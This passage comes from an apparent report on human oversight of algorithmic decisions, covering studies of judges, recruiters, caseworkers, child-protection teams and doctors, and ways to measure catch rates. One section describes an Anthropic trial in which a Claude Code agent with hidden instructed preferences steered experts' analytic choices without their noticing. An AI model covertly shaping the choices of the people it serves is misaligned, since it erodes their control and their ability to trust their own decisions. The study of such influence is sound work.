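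Applicants whom managers passed over and hired later stayed longer than the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them, the opposite of what we would expect if managers had good reasons for their overrides. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. People still available a month later may not be typical of everyone a manager passed over, but the researchers found no link between delays in hiring and the quality of hires.

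A manager might override the system to hire a more productive worker, even if that person would leave sooner. But at the six firms that recorded output per hour, people hired by managers who often overrode the system produced no more than others did. At least some of the overrides therefore probably came from mistakes or personal preferences.

However, the jobs were simple, and the recruiters had little chance to learn from their mistakes because they did not supervise the people they hired. The researchers expect a manager's judgement to be worth more where the work is complex. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that results from particular firms and tests do not establish that less discretion is always better.

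A newer study suggests that people can improve on recruitment software when the standard is whether suitable men and women have equal chances of being chosen. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact. Since 2023 they have first seen a list of recommended candidates, which they may use or ignore. Recruiters who ignored the list did better by this standard than the software alone, and those who looked at the list and then searched for more candidates did best.

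The recruiters couldn't see names, photographs or gender, so they were not simply selecting women to balance the numbers. But they decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, partly based on how hard the job was to fill, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from those where they didn't. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired. Because a gender-balanced list can still contain poor candidates, Kaya and Bogers's results neither confirm nor contradict the finding that overrides lead to worse hires.

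### Swedish caseworkers with two aims

An employment service has a harder task than a bail judge because its goals can conflict. Sweden's Public Employment Service tries to help the people most at risk of long-term unemployment and to get as many people as possible into work. Its algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work without help. It recommends independent job search for those with good chances and a support programme, such as coaching or training, for those with poor ones.

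Suppose a programme has one place left. Anna has a 20 per cent chance of finding work without the programme and a 25 per cent chance with it. Björn's chance would rise from 50 to 65 per cent. Anna needs the place more, but Björn would gain three times as much from it. The algorithm would choose Anna because it predicts only how people would fare without the programme. A caseworker who chose Björn would have a legitimate reason to override the algorithm, even if its predictions were perfectly accurate.

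In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) tested whether caseworkers' overrides served either aim, using 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so she could use the method that Angelova and colleagues had developed for judges.

On average, caseworkers' departures from the algorithm served neither need nor efficiency better than strict adherence would have. If caseworkers are good at giving places to the people who most need them, the people left to search alone should find work easily. Rambjer found that this group's employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed the algorithm strictly and given out the same number of places. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. To test efficiency, she compared jobseekers who happened to meet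 a caseworker who often departed from the algorithm with those whose caseworker rarely did. The first group was less likely to find work.

The caseworkers' departures from the algorithm made matters slightly worse, even though it made plenty of mistakes they could have corrected. It classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification, and it relied heavily on where people lived. The service updated it in April 2023 because it performed so poorly.

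Poor prediction doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Caseworkers who turned down a recommendation for job search assistance had to record why. Rambjer found that when they left people to search alone because they thought those people had good chances, those people found work more often than randomly chosen jobseekers would have. So the caseworkers could partly predict who would find work, and Rambjer infers that they often had other aims in mind. The records don't fully show what those aims were. They also don't always show directly whether a caseworker departed from the recommendation, so Rambjer had to infer some decisions from whether a jobseeker started a programme within three months.

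Caseworkers may have overridden the algorithm partly to make decisions fairer between groups. It recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work justified, and caseworkers offset this by giving more places to people born in Sweden. Employment among the Swedish-born fell as a result, and employment among immigrants did not change.

### Child protection staff who noticed wrong scores

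Staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. For each report, they see a score for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. A study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that staff were less likely to follow the miscalculated scores, even where overriding them required a supervisor's approval.

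This design avoids the selective outcome problem because the researchers could identify wrong displayed scores by recalculating them, without relying on what later happened to the child. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could become suspicious of a score that fitted neither. The finding doesn't show that staff caught most of the wrong scores, or that they were right to disagree with correctly calculated ones.

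Another study of the county, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool would have sent investigators to Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than to white children. The staff's decisions reduced that gap to nine points. Staff could have narrowed the gap by leaving Black children in danger, so researchers need to know what happened to the children before they can tell whether the decisions improved.

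### A trial that followed the children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reported families an investigator should visit. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a risk score from 1 to 20, but it was free to ignore any score, however high. The total sample was 4,681. Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records, which cover them whether or not anyone investigated their families.

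The teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group. Those teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, without investigating more families overall.

The teams' notes suggest that the score helped indirectly. It summarised the family's history, which a team would otherwise have had to piece together in a few minutes, and teams with the score wrote more about the household and about what had changed since earlier reports. The gains came mainly from complicated cases and cases in which the team had expressed doubt. They did not come from deferring to the score, since children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated.

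This may help explain why, in the Douglas County meetings, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a similar score. Someone who looks only for reversed decisions will miss the score's effect on what people discuss. But the two studies covered different groups of workers, so the link is only a possibility.

The trial's results on race are less certain. When teams had the score, they investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and harm to those children did not noticeably increase. But Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups roughly halved, though the changes were not statistically significant.

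Grimon and Mills estimated that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They did not test this by letting the algorithm decide alone for any group, which would have been unlawful and impractical, so the estimate relies on assumptions about decisions nobody made. The finding that the tool helped the teams is stronger because it comes directly from random assignment.

### What college advisers did with their discretion

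When an alert warns that a student may drop out, an adviser mainly has to decide what to do, rather than whether to agree with it. Georgia State University tested an advising programme that combined such alerts with regular meetings and reviews of students' degree plans. After four years, students in the programme had grades 0.16 points higher on average than a randomly chosen comparison group, and after six years their graduation rate was 7 per cent higher.

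*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the advisers' work depended on information that no algorithm could have had. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with 520 students. After each meeting, the adviser ticked the actions they had taken on a list of 20, such as correcting a timetable or sending the student to a careers counsellor, and sometimes added a comment.

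The researchers compared students who looked alike in the university's data. Suppose two students have the same grades, background and test scores, and an adviser sends only one of them to a tutor. If she chose at random and tutoring had no effect, her choice would not predict how the two students did later. If the students she sent to a tutor regularly did better or worse than their matches, either the tutoring had an effect or she had noticed something that wasn't in the data. Five kinds of action showed this kind of difference, and they made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did.

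As Schechtman and colleagues point out, passing the test is necessary for expert judgement but doesn't prove it. An adviser who gave useful advice at random would also pass, because the advice itself would change the results. A few actions might also pass by luck, since one test in 20 does at the usual threshold. The advisers' comments make skill a more likely explanation, because they mention money troubles, family circumstances and career plans that students had told them about and that were not in the data.

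The study can't show how often advisers overrode an alert, because the university could not supply the historical risk scores. It also doesn't separate the advisers' contribution from that of the alerts. Of the eleven institutions in the wider trial, Georgia State was the only one with significant benefits. Differences between advisers may partly explain why the same type of programme evidently does not work everywhere.

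### Why the studies disagree

Not all the studies used the same baseline. If people get 70 of 100 decisions right alone and 75 with a tool, while the tool alone would get 80, a researcher could correctly report that people benefit from the tool, compared with working alone, or that their overrides do harm, compared with the tool alone.

| Setting | What the study compared | Information people had and the tool lacked |
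|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Judges with the tool, and the tool alone | The hearing and parts of the report on the defendant |
| Hiring managers | Managers who overrode often and seldom | Interviews and CVs |
| Swedish caseworkers | Caseworkers with the tool, and the tool alone | A conversation with the jobseeker |
| Allegheny hotline | Responses to wrong and correct scores | The caller's account |
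| Child protection trial | Teams with and without the tool | The new report and the team's discussion |
| Georgia State | Advisers' choices and what student data could explain | What students told them in meetings |

Differences in the comparison explain only part of the disagreement, because Grimon and Mills also estimated that their teams did better than the tool alone. The teams had the new report they were deciding about, while the child protection score used only past records. The bail algorithm already took account of the charges. The facts it left out, such as a missing telephone number, were often irrelevant, and most judges gave them too much weight. The benefit of the extra facts probably outweighed the noise that people add in the teams' decisions, but not in those of most judges.

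Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges found useful. Even those judges would then have less to contribute and could lose their advantage.

People who override a tool may also be pursuing something it doesn't predict. A visit may not help the highest-risk child most, since the agency may already have done all it can for her. Grimon and Mills think the teams they studied took this into account, which would explain how the teams helped children without investigating more of the high scorers. This defence of overrides isn't available in bail cases, because the law recognises only the risk of misconduct. It was available to caseworkers in Sweden, but their overrides did not improve employment either. Defending an override this way requires stating the other aim and checking whether the override served it.

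Individuals also differed widely from the average. About a tenth of the judges and a fifth of the Swedish caseworkers did better than the algorithm by the researchers' main measure. These differences were not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. A rule that made everyone follow the recommendation would improve most people's decisions but make the best performers' decisions worse.

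The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates, so how often people override is a poor guide to how well they judge. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, suggests why unskilled people may override too much. In his model, only skilled workers ever know better than the algorithm, so following it makes a worker look unskilled. Unskilled workers therefore override it to protect their reputation, although they would do better to follow it. Fear of blame has the opposite effect, so in an office with both pressures, people would make some overrides to protect their reputation and avoid some justified ones for fear of blame.

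None of these studies varied how much effort an override took, so they can't show whether forms and approvals prevent bad overrides or good ones. The Swedish caseworkers had to record reasons for some departures and get a committee's approval for others, and their departures still did harm on average. The Allegheny staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval and still resisted wrong scores. Requirements that are the same for everyone hinder a judge who notices relevant facts as much as one who is still thinking about the previous day's violent crime.

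An employer could instead give more freedom to people whose past overrides had worked out well. Courts might be able to do this, since the judges in the study each heard about 600 cases and defendants were randomly assigned to them. The recruiter who chooses 12 of 400 applicants to interview has far fewer results to go on, and she will never find out how the other 388 would have done.

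## Controlled experiments: whether people notice that the system is wrong

In an experiment, researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by choosing cases whose answers they already know. Participants usually decide a series of cases with advice they believe comes from software, and the researchers control which advice is wrong. The researchers can then compare the accuracy of people alone, the software alone, and people with the software's help. They can also calculate the catch rate, which is seldom possible with workplace records.

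Participants in these experiments can usually override the system with a click, and they don't have to give a reason. So when they accept a wrong recommendation, it can't be to avoid paperwork or discipline. Either they missed the mistake or they trusted the software more than their own judgment.

### Doctors and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what doctors do when a reliable system breaks down. They recruited 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each also shown as a graph, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

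The researchers told participants that they would have help from an AI system that had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. They had actually edited the system's recommendations so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the graph also came from a different recording than the sound, to give participants another clue that something had broken.

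With the system's help, participants classified 81 per cent of the first ten recordings correctly and 58 per cent of the last ten. Every recommendation for the last ten was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer was an override. Participants therefore caught 58 per cent of the system's errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness and harder recordings probably don't explain the decline. Schlicker and colleagues caution that they can't fully separate the effect of the bad advice in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs.

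Two suggested standards for successful oversight are that people with the system should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the system, which was right 90 per cent of the time. In the other three, they corrected some of the system's mistakes and did better than it did alone, but worse than unaided people.

Half of the 40 recommendations were wrong, yet when the researchers asked open questions afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Participants never saw the right answers, so they could detect the decline only by noticing that they disagreed with the system more often or by noticing the mismatched graphs.

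When they disagreed with the system, some doctors seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the software. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers had dropped measurably by the third block, though the answers were about as good as before. Trust in the system did not drop measurably until the fourth. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance and call it tentative.

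*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives an idea of how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were shown suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

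| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others but still got more than half of those cases wrong. The table compares performance with good advice to performance with bad advice, not to performance without advice, so part of each gap reflects the help that good advice gave. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no detectable difference, but only 11 of the participants were experienced physicians.

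### Choosing job candidates with biased advice

A biased recommendation is harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis, because each choice may look reasonable by itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 Americans online, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers had picked four CVs of similar quality, two for white candidates and two for Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants who avoided that candidate therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others.

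Each participant handled one vacancy without advice and three with it. The simulated software could be unbiased, moderately biased or so biased that it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the software favoured the white candidates and the estimated share of participants who chose both of them.

| Software's advice | Favoured white candidates | Participants, well-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
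|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately biased against them | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. In a University of Washington (2025) announcement, the lead researcher, Kyra Wilson, said that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". The results are bleaker than that, because most people followed even the most obvious bias. Participants who rated the advice as poor also changed their choices. When the software strongly favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, they were 44.6 per cent less likely to prefer white ones than they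 had been without advice.

The experiment probably makes people look more compliant than they would be if the candidates differed clearly. Since the four were about equally good, a participant could follow the software without choosing a worse candidate, and it settled a choice she might otherwise have made at random. She also saw each kind of bias only once, so she had little chance to notice a pattern. But real recruiters often choose between similar candidates in a hurry, and a small bias in each choice can exclude many people when one tool is used for thousands of vacancies.

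Inattention also affected some decisions. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 cases (15 per cent), although the software never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues excluded those cases and others affected by a mistake in the advice they had shown, leaving 1,526. The figures in the table therefore describe the more attentive decisions.

Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing seemed to make participants' choices about 13 per cent less stereotyped. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't count on such a test to correct its software.

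*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times which of two applicants to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to pay back. Participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

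Gaudeul and colleagues randomly gave participants no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. They warned participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, but neither influenced their choices much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice.

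The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they tended to favour men and discriminated against Italians. The two findings are compatible, because a small effect on each of several thousand choices can change the overall result when people are nearly evenly divided. The participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. By that measure they kept their discretion, and they used part of it to favour applicants from their own country, whichever system advised them.

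A summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The Commission's experiment supports this, but for a different reason than Wilson's American experiment, in which participants passed on the software's bias because they deferred to it. The Commission's participants were also biased themselves, so giving them more freedom to override the software would not necessarily have made the results fairer.

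Several differences between the experiments could explain why one group followed the advice so much more closely. The Commission's participants were professionals, they had stated their own preferences before they started, and they had to weigh applicants who differed in age, education and income. Wilson's participants had little except the recommendation to base their decisions on. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered.

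Most of the Commission's participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. That comparison may make the software look better than it is, because the researchers trained it on the results of the same group of applicants and did not test it on a separate group.

### Predicting a pupil's result

There seem to be no experiments on teachers who see an AI mark before they mark a pupil's work. The nearest is an experiment at ETH Zurich, reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), in which 292 participants, mostly students, predicted how well American pupils had done in a national maths test. Participants were given short profiles of 20 pupils. Each profile listed nine facts, such as the family's economic position, the pupil's favourite subject and how many of the pupil's friends were not going to college.

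Before each set of five profiles, participants chose whether to get predictions from an algorithm or from another person. They knew that both were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles (places on a scale of 100). One group had to submit the predictions as they were, and the other group could adjust them.

The right to adjust predictions made the algorithm more attractive but the results slightly worse. Participants without this right chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and those with it did so 7 percentage points more often. The average error was 17.4 percentiles for predictions that nobody could change and 18.0 for those that participants could. These averages cover both the algorithm's and the other person's predictions, since participants made both less accurate.

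The difference of 0.6 percentiles is small, but participants' choice of which predictions to adjust is more troubling. They changed 64 per cent of the more accurate predictions but only 60 per cent of the worst ones, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. When they changed a prediction, they moved it by an average of 11.3 percentiles if it was fairly accurate and 9.6 if it was badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

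However, they had little chance of succeeding. The largest errors presumably concerned pupils who had done much better or worse than others with similar profiles, and participants saw the same nine facts as the algorithm. They could not distinguish a girl who excelled despite an unpromising profile from a girl with the same profile who did not. Without a fact that the algorithm lacked, such as Meehl's broken leg, they could only add noise. A teacher who has taught the girl for a year has such facts, so the results apply more to an official who decides from the file than to a classroom teacher.

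The participants did not seem to realise that they were doing harm. Those who could adjust rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, against 41 in the other group. When asked how often people should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants gave an average answer of 75 on a scale where 100 meant always. Employers who offer staff an override button may therefore get more willing and happier users without getting better decisions.

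### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means making people think about a case before they can rely on the software, most simply by having them record their own judgement before they see the advice. The idea is that people who see the advice first will look for reasons to agree with it, but if they have already formed a view, they can use the advice to check it. The Colorado caseworkers worked in this order and seldom changed their minds after seeing a score.

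Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in a series of criminal cases and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own verdict. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they received it first.

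The heart-sound trial gave the opposite result in its last block, where the system was always wrong. Participants who had judged first got 52 per cent of those cases right, while those who had seen the recommendation first got 65 per cent right. The first group had their own, better answers in front of them and changed some to match the system's.

This does not establish that judging first does harm. There were only 24 people in each group, and their scores varied widely. From the published averages and standard deviations, the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about

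√(22.65² / 24 + 26.70² / 24) ≈ 7.1 points,

so chance could plausibly have produced it. The two groups did follow significantly different patterns over the four blocks, but their average accuracy over the whole experiment was almost the same. The trial is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it made things worse.

A simple calculation suggests why it might fail. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases, believes that the system is right in 96 per cent, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree about a recording, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the system is

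(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

The researchers told the participant that the system is 96 per cent accurate, and on that basis she should change her answer. She puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong at only 0.14, and the threshold model requires 0.5 for an override even when overriding is free. Recording her own judgement first does not correct her belief about the system's accuracy. If she knew that the accuracy had fallen to 50 per cent, she would put the chance that the recommendation is wrong at 0.80, and she should keep her answer.

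The number of disagreements could have corrected her belief. On the same assumptions, she would disagree with the system about twice in ten cases if it was 96 per cent accurate, five times if it was 50 per cent accurate, and eight times if it was always wrong. Participants who judged first could have counted, but few people count disagreements while trying to make out a heart murmur. A hospital could count for them if the software stored both their answers and the system's. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice that a system has changed.

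Judging first may therefore work better when people have good reason to trust their own view, and when the system makes isolated mistakes instead of failing completely. It takes more time, though Schlicker and colleagues point out that it might help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. An employer who introduces it should not expect it to make up for a misleading claim about the software's accuracy.

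### Experts who adopt the agent's preference

The questions in the medical experiments had a right answer. Much professional discretion concerns questions with more than one defensible answer, where a system can't be plainly wrong but can still decide the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tests the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the test with its own product.

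Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, asked 50 professional analysts to work out whether an advisory programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive, and to recommend expanding or ending the programme. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. They faced four decisions with two reasonable options each, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. Unknown to the analysts, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

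The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. The result would be the same if the agent had settled 72 per cent of the decisions and the analysts had chosen its option in half of the rest.

These technical choices largely determined the conclusion. Knowing only which options the agent had favoured, the researchers could predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had a much smaller effect, which may have been chance. A manager who checked only whether the analyst had made the final recommendation freely would have missed the agent's influence on the technical choices. Bovens and Zouridis made a similar point about the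 software designers at the Dutch grants office.

Few of the analysts acknowledged the agent's influence. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half said that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they were not confused about what they had chosen. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had persuaded the analysts or whether they had gone along with it to save effort.

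This matters for any rule that relies on written reasons, because an analyst who adopts the agent's option and gives its argument as her own leaves the same record as one who thought of it herself. The reason may also be a good one. To know who made the choice, a reader would need to see the conversation or the analyst's opinion from before it began.

Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side than if it agreed with them. This is consistent with the heart-sound trial, although it doesn't test cognitive forcing because the analysts had not recorded a judgement under a formal procedure.

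There was no evidence that the agent's options were mistaken, so it would be wrong to call all this automation bias. The analysts may even have been wise to accept its help. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, says that 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the agent cut the typical time from 90 minutes to 65. The report also describes a danger when many teams use the same model. If the model always leans the same way on an open question, the teams will seem to have reached the same answer independently. The researchers suggest that agents present the best arguments for both options or ask for the user's opinion first.

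The trial was small, and the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, as KIberblick notes. Late registration leaves more room to choose a favourable analysis, though it could hardly explain an effect this large. A more important limitation is that the agent was deliberately given preferences through hidden instructions. An agent without them might be less insistent, or might raise both options unprompted.

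### What the laboratory leaves out

Decisions in an experiment don't affect real patients or job applicants. Participants in the Zurich experiment could earn up to 15 francs for an accurate prediction, and Wilson's received $8.65 whatever they chose. People may take more care when someone's health depends on the answer, but they may also be more hesitant to rely on their own judgement, especially if the software has a good reputation.

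Real work is also busier than these experiments. Schlicker's participants sat in a quiet room, replayed each recording as often as they liked and had nothing else to do, unlike the hiring managers in the ICO's inquiry. But a doctor on a ward has more information, because they can examine the patient, look at other test results and ask a colleague. A participant with only a recording and a graph can't discover that a patient is on dialysis, as the nurse Adam Hart did.

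Mistakes are also much more common in the laboratory than at work. In the heart-sound trial, half of the recommendations were wrong, a rate no hospital would knowingly accept. Frequent mistakes give people more chances to become suspicious, so a reviewer whose software is wrong once in 200 cases might catch a smaller share of its mistakes. But such an accurate system would also do less damage, and an isolated absurd recommendation might stand out more than a gradual decline. One way to test whether reviewers notice mistakes at work is to place known ones, called seeded errors, among real cases.

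The experiments also leave out employers. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, the professionals said their job was to represent the company's view, and they were unwilling to challenge the company's guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. A bank clerk who thinks the software is unfair may therefore follow it because she believes the bank wants her to, and an anonymous online task would not reveal this.

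Finally, participants risked nothing by disagreeing with the software, while professionals can be held responsible for doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who depart from an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors believe this, following the system protects them from some of the blame, as the threshold model assumes. The heart-sound trial measured how often participants gave the right answer against the system's advice, but a doctor who expects to defend her decision in court might notice just as many mistakes as they did and correct fewer of them.

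## How to measure whether oversight is substantive

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from the same software, and 100 are wrong. Each team overrides 80.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 8 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 72 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 8% |
| False-override rate | 2.2% | 8% |
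| Wrong decisions left | 60 | 164 |

Without any review, 100 decisions would have been wrong. Team A cut that number to 60, and Team B raised it to 164. Both teams had the same override rate, so a manager who looked only at that rate would think they were equally good. Team B overrode right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so the manager could have matched its results by overriding 80 cases chosen at random.

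The override rate still has some use as a warning. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. But a plausible rate is little proof of real review. Both teams' override rate of 8 per cent is close to the software's true error rate of 10 per cent.

### Three questions and the measures that fit them

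To measure whether oversight is substantive, one has to ask whether the person could depart from the recommendation, whether she considered doing so, and whether departing helped. The answers can differ. According to the former employees, a case manager at naviHealth could consider every patient carefully and still not be free to depart from the forecast. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied were free to depart and did so, but got worse results than the algorithm.

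*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents, shows why one measure of oversight can't replace the others. It separately measured how well participants thought they had checked the work, what they did to check it, and whether they found the defects. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

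| Measure | How to compute it | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about authority and penalties | Ask what happened after past overrides, and check the answers against written rules | Could she depart? |
| Time per case | Time from opening a file to deciding | Did she consider it? |
| Low-ranked cases opened | Share of files opened in each band of scores | Did she consider it? |
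| Weight of advice | How far she moves from her first answer towards the system's | Did she consider it? |
| Withheld recommendations | Compare random cases with and without the recommendation | Did she consider it? With known answers, did it help? |
| Seeded errors | Share of planted mistakes that she overrides | Did she consider it, and could she tell? |
| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations overridden, divided by all wrong ones | Did it help? |
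| False-override rate | Right recommendations overridden, divided by all right ones | Did it help? |
| Sample of acceptances | Have someone else decide the accepted cases again | Did it help? |
| Sensitivity and bias | Combine the catch rate and the false-override rate | Sensitivity: did it help? Bias: could she depart? |

### Finding the mistakes that people accepted

The catch rate and the false-override rate have to be read together, since a reviewer who overrides everything catches every mistake. Both require knowing which recommendations were wrong, including those that nobody questioned. Later outcomes sometimes show this, but often the decision makes them impossible to observe. Comparing bail judges at equal release rates gets around this problem, but the method needs many cases assigned by chance. Few employers have enough, so most will need a second opinion on a sample of cases.

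The sample must include acceptances. A manager who rereads only Team A's 80 overrides will find 60 good ones and 20 bad ones and learn nothing about the 40 mistakes that the team let through. Suppose he also has an expert decide 200 of the 920 accepted cases again, and she finds nine mistakes. Scaled up, that is about 41, so he estimates the catch rate at

60 / (60 + 41) ≈ 59 per cent.

With so few mistakes in the sample, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 47 to 80 per cent. The same procedure would put Team B between 6 and 13 per cent, so 200 cases are enough to tell a good team from a useless one, but too few to rank two decent teams.

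The expert should not see the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, because either could pull her towards the same mistake. She will also be wrong sometimes. If two experts often disagree about the same files, those files raise questions with more than one defensible answer, and a catch rate for such questions means little.

Comparing catch rates over time can also mislead. Suppose a new version of the software stops making 50 of the 100 mistakes, all of them among the 60 that Team A used to catch. The team now catches 10 of the remaining 50, so its catch rate drops from 60 to 20 per cent, even though it is as careful as before and the number of wrong decisions is still 60. Better software tends to leave the harder mistakes, so a falling catch rate is a reason to look at the cases before blaming the reviewers.

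### Ability and willingness

A reviewer may catch few mistakes because she can't recognise them or because she is reluctant to act on her doubts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of AI in its terms, as a search for cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The usual formulas are

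sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

bias: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-override rate)],

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent.

Team A has a sensitivity of 0.25 + 2.01 = 2.26 and a bias of 0.88. Team B has a sensitivity of zero and a bias of 1.41. A positive bias means that a team leans towards accepting recommendations, which isn't a fault in itself. When nine recommendations in ten are right and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a team with Team A's sensitivity does best with a bias of ln(9) / 2.26 ≈ 0.97. Team A's bias of 0.88 is below this, so it is slightly too ready to override.

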